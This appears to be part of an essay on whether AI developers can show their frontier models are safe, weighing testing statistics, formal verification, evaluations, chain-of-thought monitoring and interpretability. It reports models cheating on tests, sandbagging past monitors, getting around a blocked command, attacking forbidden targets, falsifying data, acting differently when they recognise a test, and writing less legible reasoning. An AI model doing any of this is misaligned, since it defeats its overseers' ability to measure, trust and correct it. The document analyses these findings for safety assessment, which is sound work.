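Driverless cars are a closer comparison, since they also use machine learning in places their designers do not control. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans die in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A real fleet would have some deaths, and estimating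 its death rate to within 20% at the same level of confidence would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100 cars.

Kalra and Paddock found that because injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, a few million miles without one would be enough to compare the cars with human drivers. Martyn Thomas (2016) added on an engineers' mailing list that the comparison works only if the cars encounter the same range of conditions as the human drivers, equally often. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to the same list, criticised comparing cars in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones.

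This suggests that AI developers can use testing to measure how often a model makes frequent, minor errors, such as giving ordinary users wrong medical advice, but not how often it would cause the rare, extreme harms that lead people to ask for an affirmative safety duty. Kalra and Paddock concluded that driverless car developers would need other ways of demonstrating safety, and that some uncertainty would remain even then. They recommended regulations that could change with the technology, and did not conclude that driverless cars should stay off the roads.

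### What Rice's theorem rules out

If testing is too weak, a developer might try mathematical proof. One objection is that computer science has already shown this to be impossible. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, partly from limits in logic and computability, that complete control over advanced AI is unattainable. Rice's theorem is the result most directly relevant to safety checks. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

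Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print a certain secret. For any program P, we can build a program Q that runs P silently and then prints the secret. Q prints the secret exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the checker cannot exist. The same difficulty applies to checking whether a program will ever cause harm, even if someone could define harm precisely.

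The theorem leaves a great deal open:

- **Particular programs.** There is no procedure for all programs, but people prove things about individual programs all the time.
- **Programs built for checking.** Engineers can restrict themselves to designs that they know how to verify. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is practical only for systems designed to suit it.
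- **Checkers that may give up.** A checker can be right whenever it approves a program and reject everything that it cannot settle. It will reject some safe programs, which is the right way round under an affirmative safety duty.
- **Programs with finite inputs.** A language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its prompts and replies always finishes, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. In principle, someone could try every prompt.

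Testing every prompt is impossible in practice. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that can write and run its own programs without a time limit is closer to the case the theorem covers.

Rice's theorem is therefore a weak argument for the feasibility objection. The same argument would apply to airliner software, which regulators approve. The practical obstacles to proof are a much stronger argument, and they don't depend on the theorem.

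### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed proposal for using proof is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. Their paper supports the affirmative duty for systems above some threshold of risk or capability. They think current practice, which mainly looks for bad behaviour and patches it, cannot provide the evidence that the duty calls for. Their proposal has three parts:

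- a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A powerful AI's outputs would pass through this system before taking effect. Suppose an AI controls a chemical plant. The world model would describe how valve settings change the pressure in a tank. The specification might require the chance of the pressure passing a certain level to stay below 1 in a million, and the verifier would block any setting that it could not prove met this requirement. The main attraction is that nobody has to understand the AI that proposes the settings.

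In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, says he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. First, even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Simplifying the arithmetic does not help, because computers round numbers, and a proof that ignores the rounding is about a different model. Second, if a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend that effort asking directly what might go wrong.

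The objection about size is weaker against this proposal than it seems, because the verifier can check the model's outputs rather than its weights. The objection about the world model is much harder to answer. Andrew Dickson raised it in an essay on the limits of formal verification, using the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool that explored every state of the design to show that the landing computer's software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

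Dickson also considered the proposal that machines for making DNA should come with proof that they cannot make anything dangerous. Predicting what a new virus would do, he argued, would require simulating years of a human body's life. The leading simulation of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a valid proof, a customer could not easily check that their machine matched the one described in it. Hatfield-Dodds described the same idea as asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

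*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) accepts that a guarantee is always about a model of the world, but argues that this model can be sound without being exact. For example, a claim that a tank will stay below 50 degrees can be true and useful even if nobody can say what the temperature will be. A sound world model allows for more possibilities than will occur, so anything proved safe in it is safe in reality, provided that reality is one of those possibilities. It also does not need complete data about the starting conditions. The paper adds that engineers can attach a monitor that compares events with the world model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. If operators have to renew each proof after a short period, the world model does not need to predict far ahead.

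The reply also argues that a proof need not promise zero risk. Agustín Martinez Suñe made the same point to Dickson, saying that a specification can include probabilities and that the aim is to bound the chance of harm. This makes the proposal much more reasonable, and a proof could in principle support a claim about a risk threshold.

One commenter on the reply called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind were feasible, and argued that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That argument is a little unfair, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. Monitoring lets an operator shut down a tank that starts to overheat, but it is much less useful when the harm is quick or irreversible. For example, nobody can take back instructions for making a virus after the user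 has read them.

The proposal is therefore most promising where engineers already have good models, such as machinery, railways and aircraft. It is least promising for preventing chatbot misuse, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, because the world model would have to include what a stranger will do with the answer.

Supporters hope that AI will help build the models and write the proofs. In the discussion of the 2025 reply, a defender of the programme conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, and pointed to projects funded by ARIA, a British government research agency, as the coming tests. AI systems have since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This helps with the verifier and with proving that ordinary software is free of certain bugs, but it does not by itself produce a trustworthy model of a human body or of a bioterrorist's plans,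 which Dickson expected to be the hard part. Waiting for an AI that can build such models would also mean building a very capable AI before having the guarantee.

An engineer could plausibly prove something more modest now, that Li and Zhao's permission checker, a small program with exact rules, never passes a deletion command without the right permission. The proof would cover an important way for an agent to cause damage, but not harm that the agent does with permission.

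### How other engineers get below the limit

People fly in airliners although nobody has tested one for a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini describe the kinds of evidence that let engineers claim more than their tests alone would support. Developers of frontier models have partial versions of some of these kinds of evidence.

Knowing how a system works matters most. A bridge designer has a well-tested theory of how steel behaves and can use it to calculate what will happen under an untested load. Such a theory gives a scientific basis for strong confidence before testing. Littlewood and Strigini show that testing hardly helps without that confidence. An observer who wants to establish a typical time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe the answer before testing begins. Developers of frontier models have no comparable theory that predicts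 from a model's training what it will do in a new situation. Interpretability research is an attempt to find one.

**Safety margins** let an engineer test a beam with twice the expected load and trust it with the normal one, because load is a single quantity and more of it is worse. Software usually fails because of an odd combination of inputs, and small changes in wording can matter more than large ones. The nearest equivalent in AI is the margin in an inability argument, where the model fails even at much easier versions of a dangerous task. Difficulty behaves a little like load. A billion uses can turn a tiny failure rate into a large risk, but if the margin is real, people who repeatedly ask for something the model cannot do still do not get it. An inability argument therefore avoids much of the statistical problem, as long as the easier tasks really are steps towards the dangerous one.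 Developers lose this advantage when a model becomes capable of the dangerous task and they have to rely on safeguards.

Engineers can use component failure rates to calculate a risk too small to measure directly. Suppose a system has two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and harm occurs only if both fail. If the failures are independent, harm occurs once in a million attempts, and engineers need only about 3,000 trials of each safeguard without a failure to support the 1 in 1,000 rates. But if one safeguard fails in a tenth of the cases where the other does, harm occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often.

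Software engineers have tried to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, this improved reliability much less than independence would have, because the teams made similar mistakes and some inputs were hard for everybody. AI developers also combine safeguards, such as refusals, classifiers and account monitoring, and can measure how often each one fails. These failures are unlikely to be independent, because a disguised request that fools the model may also fool a classifier built from a similar model, and attackers will look for such requests. Account monitoring probably shares fewer of these failures, since it examines weeks of behaviour instead of one reply. Developers can test the safeguards together, but they then face the original problem of measuring a very rare event.

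A manufacturer that makes only small changes to a design can rely on the record of last year's version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no accepted measure of how similar two products are, so nobody knows how much of the old record carries over. Each new frontier model is also supposed to do things that the last one could not. Even with perfect similarity, a good record proves less than people tend to think. If a developer's method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a company whose last ten models caused no disaster, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will, which is far higher than 1 in 100,000.

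**Experience in use** can eventually provide numbers that testing cannot. American telephone switches reportedly lost no more than three minutes of service a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990, and operators knew this because they had so many switches running. An AI model that has been used billions of times has a similar record, at least for harms that someone would notice. That record applies only to that model with its particular safeguards and users, and the developer had to release the model before the record existed.

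## What can evaluations and interpretability show today?

A test can mislead a developer even with plenty of trials, because it may measure the wrong thing. A model that passes a virology exam may still be unable to guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure, and a model that behaves well in a simulated office may behave differently in a real one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evaluation gap" and concludes that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. The report adds that testing has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

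### Capability tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. If a model breaks into a well-protected system during a test, that one success is enough to show that it can. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have written poor prompts, given the model the wrong tools or stopped too early, and somebody else may later succeed.

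The best-known general measure of capability is METR's "50% time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, and then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. For a task that takes an expert *t* hours, the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))),

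where *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which this chance is 50%, which works out as e^(*a*/*b*). It describes the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the model can keep running, a confusion that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against. METR (2026) uses 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take an expert eight hours or more. For a model that succeeds at nearly all the short tasks, the estimate depends heavily on those 31.

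In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model obtained hidden code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

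| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The middle interval extends to about five and a half years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, by the first figure, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. A different scoring rule could have reversed that order.

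How to score cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure whether the model can do honest engineering work, cheating is a failure. But finding the hidden answers also takes skill, and the cheating may be the most informative part of the test for someone worried about a model getting around its controls.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was less than a working day, which helped support a judgment of low risk. The judgment about Sol may well be right, but the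 time-horizon test can no longer establish it, because its evidence shows neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

A capable model could also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released that September, describes tests in which the company told Astra to underperform, and it did so in ways that even monitors built to detect sandbagging missed. This does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it makes an inability argument harder to sustain, because the developer also has to show that the model was trying.

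Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* presents a safety case against scheming for models that are bad at deception. It describes tests of whether a model can work out facts about its own deployment and reason its way around oversight. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests "very likely" cannot scheme successfully, and they apply the argument to the Gemini models of the time. The tests partly avoid the sandbagging problem, because a model needs some awareness of its situation to know that it should fail. The argument is about the strongest claim of safety that a capability test can support, but it no longer applies once a model passes.

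### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give some volunteers access to the model, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do. This measures misuse risk more directly than any test of the model alone, because the harm depends on what a person manages to do.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, where 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. One group could consult language models and the other had only the internet. Four of the roughly 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the roughly 76 without (6.6%).

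The result is reassuring, but less so than it looks. The volunteers with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also too small to rule out a considerable effect on completing the whole sequence. A standard calculation from four and five successes gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about ten percentage points worse with a model to seven points better, which would roughly double the success rate.

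The trial therefore supports the claim that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work in the time they had. It provides weaker evidence about the most determined few, who matter most for terrorism, and no direct evidence about later models. The volunteers worked in the laboratory in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. By September 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1, the model it thought could help a novice make a known weapon.

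This lag does not make such trials infeasible. A developer could finish a model, run a trial and wait for the result, as drug companies do. Repeating this for every release would add months each time, and a larger trial that could detect smaller effects would take longer still. The objection that nobody can show the absence of uplift on the industry's present schedule is therefore more convincing than the objection that nobody can show it at all.

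### Tests of behaviour

Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The easiest to run are questionnaires, in which testers describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one example, which few models will get wrong, testers ask the model to imagine that it is a babysitter and to choose between following the parents' instructions and exposing the child to something lethal.

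Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure what they are supposed to measure. Anyone who infers an agent's behaviour from its answers has to assume that the answers still hold once the model has tools, and that behaviour carries over from one situation to another. A questionnaire states the decisive fact, whereas an agent at work may have to piece it together from emails, chat messages and files. They call their evidence preliminary and leave the question open, but the experiments described earlier, in which models refused requests in chat and carried them out with tools, are consistent with their argument. Anthropic made a related criticism in November 2026, arguing that tests that use a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation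 develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Better tests give the model a realistic job and record what it does. OpenAI built several for Astra, including some made after training had finished, so Astra could not have learned the answers. One starts just after an automatic reviewer has blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the model works on extremely hard hacking problems with an easier target nearby that it has no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

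Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of failures in these tests "does not establish" that Astra is reliable in other settings. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in the same system card, shows why. The institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to insert harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI and the institute both tested whether Astra would attack forbidden targets while struggling with a hard problem. OpenAI found a rate of 0% and the institute 12%, and neither figure is a good estimate of how often Astra would do this in real use.

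The institute also noted that Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation, and that nobody yet knew how much this influenced its actions. A model's recognition that it may be in a test is called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure it from the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, so they miss any awareness that the model does not write down.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found high rates in Astra. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a post by two OpenAI researchers, compares a safety test with similar moments in the real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. The percentages come from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

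 The table sets these figures beside OpenAI's own for Astra.

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the model voiced awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Replays of coding tasks from inside OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same replays | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research's tests, same reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
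| Hsu and Arnesen's safety test | Six models | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Comparable real use | The same six models | 4.6% to 23.5% |

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models did worse in a test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The usual worry is the reverse, that models behave better when they know someone is watching. The test checked whether an agent respects a warning that it comes across during a task. Agents that guessed this purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Telling agents only that they were being evaluated did not change their behaviour significantly, but telling them a right or wrong purpose moved the results a long way in opposite directions. The match between the test and real use was approximate, and six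 models is a small sample.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, outside tester peralice (2026) reports the more familiar pattern in another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task with an opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, tests make some models look worse than they are and others look better, and a developer who does not know the direction of the error cannot correct for it.

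Apollo Research's tests of Astra show how a model's recognition of tests can weaken a safety claim. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model so often recognised the tests. In 2025, special training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but Apollo could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested explained part of the drop.

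*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing group Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect tests. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), each generation of models detects tests more easily, so a new model may recognize a test environment as artificial even if its predecessor did not.

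One remedy is to build tests out of real work. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation as it was, and had the new model produce the final turn while another model simulated the responses of its tools. A monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times (0.063%) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). Among the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which by the rule of three suggests a rate below about 1 in 18,000 in tasks like these. This is useful evidence about ordinary office programming, but not about attempts to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI also asked a judge to tell the replays from the originals. The judge mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

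These replays require records of private conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot have these records, so the most informative evidence about a frontier model is often available only to the company that built it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would begin assessing its models and monitoring systems from inside the company. A regulator enforcing an affirmative safety duty would need similar access.

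Behavioural tests are most useful for comparing models on the same tasks. Gray Swan, a testing company, measured how often models exploit a flaw in a scoring system instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the models, but it does not follow that Astra's rate in use is 0.8%, or that Astra is safe enough.

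### Reading the chain of thought

Since tests may not match real use, developers also watch models as they work. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and a second model can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how reliably an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI scores it by combining the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches with the share of good behaviour it does not flag. If the two shares are multiplied, a monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it also flags all good behaviour.

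In June 2026, METR found this kind of monitoring somewhat reassuring. Sol's faults, which included cheating and hiding its misbehaviour, were fairly obvious, and OpenAI had found and reported them. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also detect something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. It credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, since penalising bad reasoning there may teach a model to stop writing it down. But METR also warned that if future models showed far fewer faults, it might become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. It saw no way to settle that question with pre-release tests alone, because the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

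Ten weeks later, OpenAI released a model with far fewer visible faults and a less revealing chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that "GPT-6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Astra tends to write shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and it can do more without writing any reasoning. It can also control how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary problems along with rules about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with this kind of control might also be able to write misleading reasoning.

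Some of OpenAI's results are also encouraging. It got its evidence of evasion largely by telling the model to evade, and it found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need long reasoning remain harder to conceal. Monitors given the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better than those given only the reasoning. In one set of tests, a very sensitive monitor with the full record caught nearly every act of sabotage, but such a monitor also raises many false alarms. The system that OpenAI runs day to day sometimes did not give these acts the priority needed to alert its security team.

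Lower monitorability also weakens some of the other evidence. The monitor in the 54,218 replays judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so if Astra writes down less of its reasoning, the number of flags could fall without any improvement in behaviour. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Astra also did better in tests that look only at its actions. But OpenAI has no independent way to tell how much of the improvement is real.

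The company does not know why the change happened. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that the new model's architecture did not cause its greater control. Outside experts worried about the architecture for another reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model repeat internal steps before writing anything. Several safety researchers told the magazine that rivals might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI researchers had helped write a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

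OpenAI has said that if monitorability keeps falling at this rate, it would probably soon lose much of its confidence that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the system card does not specify the limit. So for now, a developer can claim that it would probably notice clumsy or drawn-out misbehaviour. This claim is weaker for subtle acts that need little written reasoning, and weaker than it was for the previous model.

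### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could in principle avoid these difficulties, because a model that behaves well only during tests should differ internally from one that always behaves well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Researchers had learned to find "features", patterns of activity that correspond to ideas, and to trace how one leads to another. They had found more than 30 million in a medium-sized model, although Amodei thought that even a small one might contain a billion. In an experiment he described, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several of the other teams identified it, some making good use of interpretability tools. He hoped that a kind of brain scan would eventually reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

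In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued against relying on interpretability to detect deception. Current tools explain only part of what happens inside a model, and they introduce errors. To show that a model is not deceptive, researchers would have to know that the unexplained part contained nothing important. Nanda still thought the research was worth doing as one of several layers of defence, and he doubted that behavioural tests would be highly reliable either.

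The two disagree less than the titles suggest. Amodei hoped to detect *most* problems, and Nanda denied that anyone would soon detect them with high reliability. A method that finds most problems would be very useful for fixing a model but much less useful for showing that no catastrophic problem remains, since the problem it misses may be the one that a deceptive model has hidden best.

Later research has explained small things in more detail. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how a language model determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model keeps track of how many characters it has written, compares this with the line width and checks whether the next word will fit. The researchers confirmed the explanation by altering the internal signals and observing the effect. This is impressive science, but it explains only one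 modest skill. A comparable explanation of whether a model would help to sabotage its own developer is a long way off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that practically all useful safety assessments still rely on behaviour. Janků, Reddel and colleagues, in *We have no science of safe AI*, conclude that neither interpretability nor capability tests can yet provide strong assurances.

Interpretability tools can be useful even when no one understands the model as a whole. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, as the first layer of the company's monitoring. These probes can flag activity for closer review.

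Interpretability seems to have come closest to influencing a release in Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before release, researchers identified internal signals associated with recognising a test and suppressed them. According to Longterm Wiki, an online summary of AI safety research, the model then voiced awareness of a test in 0% to 40% of cases instead of about 80%, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The original 0% misalignment rate was partly due to the model recognising the test, and suppressing the signals let researchers estimate the size of that effect, which behavioural tests alone could not do. Suppressing a signal may also disturb other parts of the model, so the higher rates are not necessarily the true ones.

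Anthropic released the model. The finding corrected one of the results behind that decision, but there is no public sign that it could have reversed the decision. For Astra, OpenAI based its confidence on behavioural tests. It mentioned monitoring internal signals as one of the alternatives it was investigating for when the chain of thought is no longer enough. No developer appears to have published a release decision that depended mainly on what its researchers found inside the model.

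## How have developers' own safety arguments held up?

Developers have kept releasing models without the assurance that interpretability might one day provide. They have usually justified this with an inability argument, which holds that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm, so they don't have to show that its safeguards work or that it deserves trust. This was the easiest safety argument to make in 2024. How well it has held up since then is good evidence about the feasibility objection, because developers had a strong interest in making it convincing.

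### Inability arguments and stronger models

In 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a model cannot do serious damage through cyberattacks. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the template builds directly on the types of argument that Clymer and colleagues had set out that year. It uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. The developer makes a claim about the whole system, breaks it into narrower claims and argues that the evidence supports each one. One narrower claim is that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack".

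Feakins and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems at the University of York, object that the template attaches evidence directly to this claim, with no argument in between. The missing argument is the hard part. Suppose a model fails 40 hacking exercises. To conclude that it poses no risk of a novel attack, the developer also has to argue that any model capable of such an attack would pass some of the exercises, that the testers brought out the model's full abilities, and that an attacker could not get more out of it. A reviewer can check these assumptions only if the developer has written them down.

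The claim is no longer tenable for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" model could introduce unprecedented ones. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September the company classed it as Critical. A developer cannot claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack if it has also classed the model as able to introduce new ways of causing severe harm. The template may still suit weaker models, such as gpt-oss-120b, which stayed below High even after OpenAI had trained it as an attacker might.

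Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that its models could not scheme has the same limitation. Astra often recognized Apollo Research's tests, which suggests that newer models will find it easier to pass tests of situational awareness. This does not refute the argument for Gemini, because Apollo's tests differ from Google DeepMind's and a model can notice a test without being able to deceive an overseer. But nobody should apply the 2025 argument to a newer model without repeating Google DeepMind's tests.

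An inability argument therefore holds only until a model acquires the ability, and the developer cannot know in advance when that will happen. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to switch to arguments based on safeguards at that point, but Anthropic found it hard to tell whether a model had reached it.

### The grey zone

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The ASL-3 measures for releasing a model mainly address the threat of chemical and biological weapons from people with fairly modest resources and expertise. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely for later.

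The scheme depended on tests that would show when a model had crossed a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy in February, it admitted that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not support a strong argument that the risk is high. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity", also known as the grey zone.

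An evaluator can learn a lot when a model fails a test and almost nothing when it passes. Take a hypothetical virology exam. A model able to give a novice serious help with a weapon would pass it 99% of the time, and a model that knows the textbooks but cannot give that help would pass 90% of the time. Before the exam, the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous.

- If the model fails, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of ten (0.01 ÷ 0.10), and the probability drops from 30% to about 4%.
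- If the model passes, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90), and the probability goes from 30% to about 32%.

As long as models failed tests like this, the results supported an inability argument. Once models pass, evaluators learn little from the result, and more tests of the same kind won't help because any broadly knowledgeable model passes them too. Evaluators need a test on which dangerous and harmless models would perform differently. Uplift trials are the obvious candidate, and Anthropic supported a large one in a laboratory. The company found the results ambiguous, especially since it had more powerful models by the time the trial ended.

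In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. These safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic later explained that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It reports that the ASL-3 standard as a whole was feasible to implement at a reasonable cost.

This episode is fairly encouraging for supporters of an affirmative duty. Anthropic did not need to settle whether its models were dangerous before adding protections, and it treated doubt as a reason not to release them without safeguards, as a regulator would under the duty. It was also able to build safeguards against modestly equipped attackers.

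The same doubt made it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would convince other companies and governments to act too, but it wrote that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case". Any rule that requires a regulator to show danger before intervening has the same problem, since the regulator would be looking at the same inconclusive evidence.

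The ambiguity about known weapons did not last long. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help a novice make one. The uncertainty now concerns new weapons, where the argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to help may go through a similar period of doubt.

### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

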